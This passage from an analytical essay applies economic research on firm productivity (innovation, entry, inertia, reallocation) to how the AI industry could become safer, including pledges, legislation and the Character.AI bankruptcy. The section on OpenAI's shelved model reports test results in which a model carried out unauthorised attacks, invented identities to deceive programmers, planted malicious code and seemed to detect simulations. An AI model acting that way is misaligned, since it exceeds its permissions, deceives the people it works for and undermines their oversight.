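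Hsieh and Klenow distrust the standard decompositions, including those of Baily and colleagues and Foster and colleagues. Economists who use these often rank firms by revenue per worker. But a firm with a better product tends to keep hiring until an extra worker brings in no more revenue there than at other firms. In Hsieh and Klenow's simplest model, the better firm therefore ends up bigger, with the same revenue per worker as every other firm. A firm with high revenue per worker may just have improved recently and not finished hiring, or it may face an unusual tax. This objection doesn't apply to safety scores, which a grader assigns directly, but it explains why Hsieh and Klenow looked for a different kind of evidence.

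### What job records reveal about innovation

No dataset records which firm improved which product across a whole economy, so researchers inferred it from how many people each firm employs. Hsieh and Klenow explain the idea with a small example. Two firms make two products each, and all four products are equally good. One of Firm 2's products then gets 8 percent better, which raises the economy's output by 2 percent. The table gives the change in each firm's share of employment, in percentage points.

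| Who makes the improvement | New firm | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, which takes the product over | – | +26 | −26 |
| A new firm, which takes the product over | +28 | −2 | −26 |
| Firm 2, which already makes it | – | −2 | +2 |

The economy gains the same amount in all three cases. But when a different firm makes the improvement, more than a quarter of all jobs move. When Firm 2 makes it, only 2 percent do, because the new version mostly takes business from Firm 2's own old version.

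If creative destruction were the main source of growth, most new jobs should appear at firms that are new or growing enormously, and most job losses at firms that are collapsing. Garcia-Macia and colleagues checked this against records of American private firms from 1983 to 2013. They found far more modest expansions and contractions than a model with only creative destruction predicts. Large firms also closed more often than that model predicts, at a rate of about 6 percent a year, compared with 8 percent for small firms. In the simplest version of the model, a firm closes only when it has lost all its products, so a firm with sixteen products would almost never close.

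The three economists then built a model that included every source of growth, and chose its settings to match ten features of the economy, including the rate of productivity growth, the share of jobs at new firms and the share of job creation that came from modest expansions. In the model, each source accounts for the following percentage of productivity growth.

| Source of growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
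|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firms improving their own products | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| Existing firms taking over others' products | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| New firms taking over others' products | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| New firms creating new kinds of product | 13 | 9 | 5 |

On these figures, existing firms supplied about two thirds of growth in the first decade and nearly four fifths in the last. The published version of the paper, by Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), has the same main conclusions.

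Hsieh and Klenow used an earlier set of estimates to break down productivity growth in 2003–13 by how fast firms were growing. New firms accounted for half of job creation but only 13 percent of productivity growth. Established firms that grew by more than 20 percent a year, which many people think drive the economy, contributed 4 percent. Firms that grew more slowly contributed almost two thirds. Even shrinking firms contributed 18 percent, since a firm can lose one product to a rival while it improves another. These figures are uncertain: when the economists revised their model, new firms' share of productivity growth for that decade rose from 13 to 21 percent.

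The method's main weakness is that it treats changes in employment as a sign of innovation. As a check, Garcia-Macia and colleagues calculated how many jobs each manufacturer would have had if its size had depended only on its measured productivity. The calculated rate of job creation was double the actual rate, and a much smaller share of it came from modest expansions. Under the method's assumptions, creative destruction could therefore play a larger role. But for 2003–13 their main model attributes 21 percent of job creation to modest expansions, compared with 36 percent in the records, so it probably overstates creative destruction in the economy as a whole.

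A source that supplies little growth can still explain most of a change in growth. New firms have become a smaller part of the American economy since the 1970s, and fewer jobs move between firms. As Gopinath (2017) noted in a commentary on *The Reallocation Myth*, Hsieh and Klenow accept this and dispute only how much it matters. They first estimated that the decline took 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points off annual growth, a small part of the recent slowdown. The revised figures, for slightly different years, give less support to that conclusion. Annual productivity growth fell from 1.66 percent in 1983–93 to 1.32 percent in 2003–13, while firms' improvements to their own products added just under 1 percentage point a year in both decades. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer takeovers of rivals' products and fewer new kinds of product.

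The evidence supports relying on existing firms for most improvement, but not discouraging new ones. Hsieh and Klenow add that firms may improve their products because they fear losing them to a rival, in which case creative destruction matters more than its share of growth suggests.

### Management consulting in Indian textile mills

The American figures cover improvements that firms chose to make, mostly because they expected to profit. A campaigner or regulator needs to know whether outsiders can get a firm to change, and whether the change lasts. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?*, a randomised trial in textile firms around Mumbai.

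These firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees on average, but badly organised. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19 percent of the factory workforce was checking and mending cloth, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

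In 2008 the researchers randomly divided 17 firms, with 28 plants in total, into 11 that would receive free consulting and 6 that would serve as a comparison. Consultants first spent about 15 days in every plant, including the comparison plants, measuring performance and giving managers a detailed diagnosis with recommendations. For the next four months they worked only with the 11 treated firms, spending about 15 days a month in each plant. They helped managers introduce 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and reviewing the records every day, and paying bonuses for good performance. Because the comparison plants also received the diagnosis, the trial measured the added effect of the four months of practical help.

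Quality defects fell by about half in the treated plants, and output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more new plants than the comparison firms.

Bloom and colleagues think the firms hadn't done this already mainly because they lacked information. Managers had never heard of some practices and didn't believe that others would be profitable. Competition hadn't forced the badly managed firms to close, apparently because the people running the better firms had too little time to manage a bigger business. The result supports the case for reform, because a few months of outside help raised standards in these mills when replacement had failed to.

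Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the trial (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The original treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. Two of the most common reasons given for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors had too little time.

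The study covered only 17 firms, so its exact figures are uncertain. AI developers also differ from textile mills in a way that makes reform harder. The mills mainly lacked information, which a consultant can supply. Leading AI developers already know about most of the precautions outsiders want, so the obstacle is more often cost or disagreement. The mills also abandoned half of a set of profitable practices, and a developer would probably abandon costly precautions sooner unless somebody kept checking.

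### How reformers hope to change AI developers

People who want to reform AI developers press them to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Reformers also want outside experts to test the models, and laws that require some of these practices.

Others take safety jobs at the developers, where they can experiment on unreleased models, argue against a risky launch, and raise the alarm if the company ignores them. Some people who worry about AI think taking these jobs is a mistake. They argue that commercial pressure determines what safety staff work on, that much safety research also makes the next model more capable, and that new recruits have little influence over either. The Indian follow-up gives some support to both sides, since it suggests that good practices depend on particular people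 and may not last after they leave.

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks one careful company can reform the others through a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so that rivals can adopt them, and its reputation for care attracts good engineers, which gives rivals a reason to match it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that the other companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have done this. This is his own account of his competitors' motives, and he has an obvious stake in it. He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

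Anthropic was a new company, so Amodei is in effect claiming that an entrant reformed the established firms. If he is right, a decomposition would record much of Anthropic's effect as within-firm change at its competitors.

He now wants legislation as well. The essay, published at the end of November 2026, proposes a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's
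- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems
- control over the pace at which the most advanced AI develops

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. After an earlier essay in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to giving so much influence to the head of the company winning that competition. Amodei also says that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Karpf and Amodei disagree more about who should design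 the rules than about whether to regulate.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its effect depends largely on how officials apply it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

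OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a large developer's internal checks can stop a valuable product. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described it as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

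News of OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came out just before DevDay, the company's event for programmers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Because OpenAI gave up something to act cautiously, the episode is better evidence of reform than a published promise would be.

It is less clear how high a standard the company was applying. A developer that holds back only models that are worse than their predecessors can still release one that is equally bad. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive programmers and put malicious code into shared software projects. It often seemed to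 detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving the newer model but thinks no private company should make such decisions. OpenAI might choose differently next time. Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and the companies further behind have strong reasons to release whatever they have. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

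### When developers weaken their pledges

The main objection to reform is that companies can undo it, as several AI developers have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels, and its reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to reverse the change it had made in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and urged Google DeepMind to reverse its change too.

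Military use is another example, alongside pause pledges. The same four companies used to ban military uses of their models, but gradually moved to seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026. This problem differs from structural inertia because the companies were able to change and then changed back.

The institute isn't a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views probably matter less here than for the grades, because anyone can compare a company's old pledge with its new one. The timing matters more, because the reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so their findings don't reflect OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra or Amodei's autumn essays.

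Some companies justify the weaker pledges by pointing to competitors. A company might promise to pause only if its rivals take similar precautions. Amodei gives a wider set of reasons for opposing a pause in AI development. He thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise to stop depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't check as they could a test result.

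The argument from competition has some force. Suppose a careful developer has 40 percent of the market and scores 70 for safety, while its rivals have the other 60 percent and score 50. The average score, weighted by market share, is 58. If the careful developer pauses and half of its customers leave for the rivals, the average drops to 54. The developer would have to raise its own score to 90 during the pause to bring the average back to 58.

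But the pledges were mainly about catastrophes, and an average is a poor measure of that risk. Suppose instead that three developers each have a model with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 14 percent. If one developer pauses, the chance falls to just under 10 percent, even if all its customers go to the other two. So although competition gives a company a reason not to pause alone, doing so would still reduce the risk, unless it made the others more reckless or removed a good influence on them.

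Reformers reply that a binding law would remove competition as an excuse for not pausing, because if every developer has to stop at the same danger level, none loses customers to a rival that carries on. A company that sincerely wants to pause but fears its competitors should welcome such a law, and Amodei's support for legislation is consistent with that. The law would also help with the problem that appeared in the Indian mills, because a legal duty remains in force when a manager leaves.

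If the law only requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the developer can rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law does influence existing firms. But it also found that these documents sometimes lacked measurable danger levels, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. To hold a company to a pause, the law would have to set the danger level itself or name a regulator to set it, and give someone outside the company the power to order a stop.

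A national law also leaves foreign competitors free to continue, so it removes only part of the excuse. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on technology exports. Even a national law is uncertain. Stanton reported that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have called for an AI bill, but President Trump may oppose it.

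## The case for replacing firms

Managers may fail to change a large organisation even when they sincerely want to, in which case an industry improves mainly when new organisations replace old ones. This argument applies whether or not a company that weakens its own pledges is acting in bad faith.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave this view its best-known form. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they proposed studying how competition and selection change a whole population of organisations, when most scholars studied how each organisation adapts. They developed the argument in a 1984 paper. Kelly and Amburgey's *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991) summarises that paper and tests its argument on American airlines.

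### Why reliable organisations resist change

The argument starts from the claim that customers, investors and staff want organisations to be reliable, sometimes more than they want them to be efficient. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle, which meant keeping spare aircraft. On 12 June 1961 it provided an extra plane for one passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the loss on the flight. People also want organisations to be accountable, meaning that they can show how they used their resources and which rules they followed. This matters most when the work is risky. A hospital may keep the public's trust when a patient doesn't recover if it can show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures. Organisations that are unreliable or can't account for themselves lose support and are more likely to close.

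An organisation needs a stable structure to perform consistently from year to year, and it gets one by setting formal goals and turning its work into standard routines. But the people inside come to have an interest in these arrangements and defend them, so the stability that helps the organisation survive also makes it hard to change. Selection therefore favours organisations that are good at repeating what they already do. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) derives a theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time.

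Hannan and Freeman called an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change, so an inert organisation can still change. They limited their claim of inertia to four core features: an organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and kinds of customer. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures with other companies, change more easily. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with age and size. They also expected attempts to change the core to raise the risk of failure, because such attempts disrupt the reliability that an organisation's survival depends on.

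Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), explain how the disruption spreads. When one department changes its rules, other departments find that their usual practices break the new rules, and their adjustments can force further changes elsewhere. General Motors adopted a plan for a more decentralised structure in 1920, then had to change its product and financial policies and the way it coordinated its divisions. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, wrote that nobody could have worked out the final arrangements from the plan. While an organisation is reorganising, it misses opportunities, its resources shrink and it becomes more likely to fail. An AI developer that gave outside testers a veto over releases might go through something similar, since the veto would affect launch dates, customer contracts and the schedule for its computing power.

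If changing an organisation's core is slow and dangerous, an industry changes mainly because some organisations close and others open. In a summary of his research, Hannan writes that inertia "makes selection a prime motor of population change".

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI safety. Customers reward a developer for being reliable towards them, which needn't protect anyone else. The theory also doesn't easily explain why four large developers weakened their pledges within a few years. A defender could reply that pledges are peripheral, and that the core of each company, building ever more capable models, has hardly changed. That may well be right, but then a newcomer's pledges are peripheral too, and outsiders should judge it by its goals, who controls it and how it makes money.

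### What happens to organisations that change

The evidence on whether core changes are dangerous is mixed. Kelly and Amburgey describe two earlier tests. Singh, House and Tucker (1986) studied voluntary organisations and found higher failure rates after changes of service area or sponsor, but not after changes of goals or structure. Haveman (1990) studied California's savings and loan associations, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Three kinds of core change raised their failure rate, and five had no detectable effect.

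Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. In October 1978 the US government stopped controlling fares and which airlines could enter or leave the industry, so the airlines had a strong reason to change. Kelly and Amburgey counted four kinds of change in strategy. An airline could widen or narrow the range of things it carried, for example by adding freight to passengers, or widen or narrow its range of other businesses by buying or selling subsidiaries. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on an airline's chance of failing.

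Across the three studies, five of the sixteen kinds of core change raised failure rates. The airline study is weak evidence that core change is safe, because it recorded only 89 changes of strategy and 62 failures, probably too few to detect a moderate effect. Hannan and colleagues think that research generally supports the theory, but Hannan is one of its creators. They concede that limiting the theory to four core features "now seems unfounded", and that researchers have counted a very wide variety of features as core. Because the definition is so loose, a supporter can always call a harmless change peripheral.

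The airlines' response to deregulation supports the case for replacement more than the failure rates do. After 1978, airlines became less likely to make three of the four kinds of change. When Kelly and Amburgey controlled for each airline's earlier changes, the drop remained clear for changes in its range of other businesses. The numbers of new airlines and of failures rose dramatically, but the failure rate did not. Kelly and Amburgey count the result as evidence against Hannan and Freeman's theory, which they took to predict more change after a shock. But advocates of replacement would expect roughly this pattern, in which old firms keep their strategies while new firms enter.

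Other studies are more encouraging for reformers. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard (1988) followed 389 voluntary organisations in Toronto and found that core changes became more common in two periods marked by new legislation, which suggests that governments can get existing organisations to change. Older organisations were also more likely to change than younger ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Baum (1990) found the same pattern among 756 day care centres in the city.

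A regulator has less reason than a shareholder to worry about how often firms fail when they try to reform. If a careless developer goes bankrupt while trying to become careful, the industry's average level of care may still rise. The greater difficulty is that managers won't voluntarily attempt a reform they expect to fail.

### American shops in the 1990s

In some industries, new producers have supplied nearly all of the improvement. American retail is the clearest example. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* (2002) that virtually all of the sector's productivity growth in the 1990s came from new establishments displacing much less productive ones. The choice of reference level probably matters little here, because if surviving establishments contributed almost nothing, there was little general progress that a formula could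 credit to new ones.

However, much of the movement of business between shops took place within firms. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) reports that the replacement of single-shop businesses by more productive branches of large national chains played a disproportionate role.

The new branch counts as growth at an existing company when the data are grouped by firm. The retail evidence therefore supports letting weak firms close and good ones expand more than it supports founding new firms.

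It also fits Hannan and Freeman's account, because an organisation built on routines should be better at copying itself than at changing, and a chain grows by opening more shops that work the same way. Advocates of new companies may not like this, since the growth comes from existing ones. The nearest equivalent in AI is a careful developer that takes over a careless one's customers. It can serve them with its existing models, so the gain would count as reallocation in a decomposition unless the careless developer closed.

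### Fast growth in Chile, Korea and China

Using the same formula, researchers had credited net entry with about 25 percent of productivity growth in American manufacturing and 72 percent in Chinese manufacturing. To explain the difference, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* that replacement matters more when an economy is growing quickly.

They applied Foster and colleagues' formula to factories in Chile and South Korea. A plant counts as entering if it was active only at the end of the period, and as exiting if active only at the start. The surveys leave out plants with fewer than about ten workers, so an existing plant that grows from eight workers to twelve could also count as entering.

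| Country and period | Yearly growth in GDP per working-age person (%) | Net entry's share of productivity growth (%) | Entrants' share of output at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea 1992–97 | 6.1 | 48 | 38 |
| Korea 2001–06 | 4.3 | 37 | 27 |
| Chile 1995–98 | 4.0 | 50 | 24 |
| Korea 2009–14 | 3.0 | 25 | 27 |
| Chile 2001–06 | 2.7 | 23 | 36 |

The figures for Chile in 1995–98 are adjusted to a five-year period, because the data cover only three years and longer periods capture more turnover. Net entry accounted for 35.5 percent of growth over the three years, and the economists multiplied this by 1.42 to estimate its share over five.

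The last column shows roughly what random turnover would have contributed, which is the benchmark Foster and colleagues used for American manufacturing. In the three periods of fast growth, net entry exceeded this benchmark by between 10 and 26 percentage points. In the two slower periods, it fell below the benchmark. Replacement seems to have contributed more than random turnover would have only when the economy was growing fast.

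The two countries benefited in different ways. In Chile's fast period, the new plants were about 28 percent more productive than the average plant had been at the start, well ahead of general progress. In Korea, new plants were less productive than the average plant at the end of each period. Korea did better than random turnover because the plants that closed were 10 to 19 percent less productive than average. Chile is therefore better evidence for founding new firms, and Korea for closing bad ones.

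Asturias and colleagues also collected results from other studies that used the same formula. In those studies, net entry accounted for an average of 22 percent of manufacturing productivity growth where GDP per working-age person grew by less than 4 percent a year, and 47 percent where it grew faster. They report that the pattern in Chile and Korea also appears when they use the Griliches-Regev and Melitz-Polanec formulas.

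A pattern like this can't show whether new firms caused the growth or growth attracted new firms. The economists built a model in which either can happen. Potential founders pay to find out how efficient their firm would be, and start it only if it looks profitable. Each year's new ideas are typically better than the previous year's. Existing firms also improve, partly by learning from others, and close when they are no longer worth running.

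The economists set the model to match the United States, with growth of 2 percent a year and a quarter of productivity growth coming from net entry. They then made three poorer versions of this economy by raising one obstacle in each until income was 15 percent lower, and observed what happened when they removed it.

In the first version, the obstacle was the cost of starting a firm. Removing it raised growth to 4.6 percent a year for five years and net entry's share of productivity growth to 60 percent. More people tried to start firms, competition became tougher, and only the more efficient newcomers went ahead.

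In the second version, the obstacle kept new firms from using the best technology. Removing it produced almost the same figures, but this time better technology led to more entry, because it made firms more valuable. A high share for net entry is therefore compatible with either a policy of spreading better methods or one of making firms easier to start.

In the third version, the obstacle was the yearly cost of staying in business. Cutting this cost raised GDP growth but lowered productivity, because weaker firms could enter and fewer had to close. A government that eased safety duties for struggling AI developers to keep the market competitive might get a similar result, with more developers but lower average safety.

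The Chinese study measured whole companies, whereas the Chilean and Korean studies counted plants. An early version, *Creative Accounting or Creative Destruction?* (Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang, 2009), attributed roughly half of productivity growth to net entry. The 72 percent that Asturias and colleagues cite comes from the version published in 2012. Part of the gap between China and the United States is due to the length of the periods studied. When Asturias and colleagues converted the Chinese results to five-year periods, net entry's share was 58 percent for 1998–2001 and 54 percent for 2001–07, so a little over half is probably the fairest figure for comparison.

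Brandt and colleagues also found that inputs moved towards the more productive firms much less in China than in the United States. Replacement may have mattered so much in China partly because this movement was weak. Its importance may not have lasted. *Where Has All the Dynamism Gone?* (Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and colleagues, 2023) describes entry and exit as the main driver of growth up to 2007 but identifies 2007–08 as an apparent turning point.

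Newcomers may do less to improve AI safety than they did to improve productivity in these economies, even though AI is growing much faster than any of them did. A new factory had a strong commercial reason to be productive and could buy better equipment than its older rivals, whereas a new AI developer has less commercial reason to protect outsiders. New developers have also tended to score low on safety so far. A possible remedy, based on the second version of the model, is for careful developers to publish their safety methods so that newcomers can start with them.

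### AI developers founded as safer alternatives

Several leading AI developers began as attempts to provide a safer alternative. Scott Alexander recounted their history in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early supporter of AI safety. OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit, saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Anthropic began when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start a more cautious company. Its president said it was making sure it had "the culture and governance to continue to responsibly explore and develop safe AI systems".

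Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

These founders were trying to set at the start the features of a firm that Hannan and Freeman thought were hard to change later. OpenAI's founders concentrated on its purpose and ownership, Anthropic's on its culture and governance, and Safe Superintelligence's on its product and how it would make money. Such companies rest on the hope that a careful team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident.

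Critics answer that each new company adds a competitor, and competition leaves everyone less time for safety. Alexander writes that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" against DeepMind, and that people worried about AI keep founding AI companies and leading investment in them. But he also argues for tolerating the careful companies, because a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow the ones that respond to it and hand the lead to less careful rivals.

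Adding a competitor can improve an industry's average safety and still raise the overall risk. Suppose again that three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, so that the chance of at least one is about 14 percent. If a fourth developer enters with a chance of only 3 percent, the average improves, but the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 17 percent. If the newcomer had replaced one of the three, the chance would have fallen to between 12 and 13 percent. If all four stay, the newcomer would have to get each of the others to cut its risk from 5 percent to about 4 percent to bring the overall chance back to 14 percent.

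Amodei claims that Anthropic has had this kind of influence, which he describes as a race to the top. But a new company may also weaken the one its founders leave. Anthropic took safety researchers from OpenAI, so some of the apparent gain from its entry may have been offset by a loss at OpenAI.

The founders' record also raises doubts about whether good intentions last. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever all came from OpenAI, which had itself begun as a safer alternative. DeepMind is now part of Google. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Founding a company with careful people doesn't seem to ensure that it stays careful, at least once it has rivals and needs large amounts of money. Safe Superintelligence's promise to avoid commercial pressure addresses this problem more directly than a written safety policy, but the company's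 investors could eventually ask for revenue.

### Forcing a developer out

Founding a safer developer does not replace the older ones if they stay in business. Advocates of replacement therefore also need a way to make unsafe developers leave the industry.

The US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can get a leading model taken off the market at short notice, but it left the company in business. Barring all of a developer's models would in effect close the company, but someone else could still buy the models and hire the engineers.

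Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that much of a developer can survive its failure. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau's *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* reported that Google had already hired the company's founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. The company faces investigations by American states and foreign regulators, and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The planned sale of its platform includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

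Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the buyer has existed only since November 2026 and belongs to a venture fund, so it has no safety record of its own. Disney, which made the opening bid, is to pay $20 million for some legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026.

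Bankruptcy can also separate a product from legal claims over harm it has caused. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy issues raised by generative AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a bankrupt company can sell assets "free and clear" of earlier claims if it meets certain conditions. The buyer may then run the same models without owing anything to people the models harmed under the previous owner. Those people would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, including the money from the sale.

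The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to make the sale subject to nine conditions on the handling of users' data. Rijo reported in early November that the draft contract included none of them (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The agreement that Smirks and Pangs signed later that month included promises about users' privacy, but they were due to end when the sale closed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The court can still add duties when it approves the sale. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its standards of safety and privacy.

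If the sale goes through as planned, the bankruptcy will remove the old owners and perhaps protect the new owner from old claims. The models and most users will move to the new owner together. The clearest safety gain is that under-18s' accounts will not transfer, but a regulator might have achieved the same gain by restricting the old company.

Such a sale could easily look like replacement in a decomposition. In the earlier example of three firms, X had a fifth of the market and a score of 20 when it left. Suppose a new owner bought X, kept its customers and changed nothing. A researcher who treated the new owner as a new firm would use Melitz and Polanec's formula to attribute a gain of 5.5 points to X's exit and a loss of 7.6 points to the new owner's entry. If the researcher reported only the exit, a change of ownership would appear to be an improvement in safety.

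Forced exit may still help by frightening other developers. Two years after Google's $2.7 billion deal, the whole Character.AI platform attracted a bid of just over $32 million. If investors blame the lawsuits for the low bid, they may press other companies to be more careful. One firm's failure would then lead the surviving firms to reform.

The staff of a company that develops the most advanced models may matter as much as the models, because they know how to build the next ones. If the company closed, its rivals would probably hire many of them. Careful engineers could take good practices with them, but engineers who built a dangerous model could build another for a new employer. To remove the danger, a regulator would need rules that apply to anyone who builds or runs such a model, or an order to delete it. Deletion works only while the developer controls every copy. If the developer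 has released the model for anyone to download, closing the company won't remove those copies either.

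## The case for moving business to the better firms, and whether markets do it

An industry can improve without any company in it changing if customers, investors and governments move their business to the better firms. This avoids the need to persuade reluctant managers to change or to have a court decide who gets a failed company's models. Buyers can act without waiting for a law, and a developer that already serves millions of people can usually serve more.

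How far this can go depends on how much firms differ and how closely their growth follows quality. When every firm's score stays fixed, the average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i s_i\,(g_i-\bar{g})(\varphi_i-\Phi)$$

where $g_i$ is the growth rate of firm $i$'s business and $\bar{g}$ is the share-weighted average growth rate. If each extra point of score adds $\beta$ to a firm's growth rate, the right-hand side equals $\beta$ times the share-weighted variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they are spread. Safety ratings and purchasing rules are attempts to raise $\beta$.

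In the earlier example, a careful developer has 40 percent of the business and scores 70 while its rivals score 50, for an average of 58. If the careful developer grows by 10 percent in a year and its rivals don't grow, the average rises by about half a point. If the rivals instead improved by one point, the average would rise slightly more. Moving customers can't add more than 12 points in total, because the average can't exceed the best developer's score. $\beta$ may also be negative. If the careful developer shrinks by 10 percent because caution makes it slow or expensive, the average falls by half a point.

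### How closely size follows productivity

More productive firms do tend to get more of the business, though this tendency is much stronger in some countries than in others. Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta's *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (2013) compared manufacturers in eight countries, mostly in the 1990s. It used the Olley-Pakes covariance, the amount by which average productivity weighted by each firm's share exceeds the unweighted average. Productivity was revenue per worker, and a firm's share was its fraction of the industry's workers.

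| Country | Covariance (log points) | Change from 1993–96 to 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | +9 |
| Netherlands | 30 | +11 |
| Germany | 28 | +14 |
| France | 24 | – |
| Hungary | 16 | +18 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | +6 |
| Slovenia | 4 | +16 |
| Romania | −3 | +25 |

The American figure means that productivity in the average manufacturing industry was 51 log points higher than it would have been if firms' sizes were unrelated to their productivity. Romania had no such gain. If the link there had been as strong as in the United States, Romanian productivity would, by this calculation, have been about 70 percent higher without any firm improving. The figures rose fastest in the three countries that were moving from central planning to markets. That fits Melitz and Polanec's finding that workers moving between surviving Slovenian firms added 12 log points to productivity in five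 years.

Part of the link probably runs the other way, from size to productivity. Every firm needs some staff however little it sells, and a large firm spreads them over more sales, which raises its revenue per worker. This also explains how the link can exist even though, in Hsieh and Klenow's simplest model, better firms grow until revenue per worker is the same at every firm.

Bartelsman and colleagues suspect that policy weakens the link in some countries. In a simplified version of their model, a firm's size depends on

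$$S_i = (1-\tau_i)\,A_i^{\rho}$$

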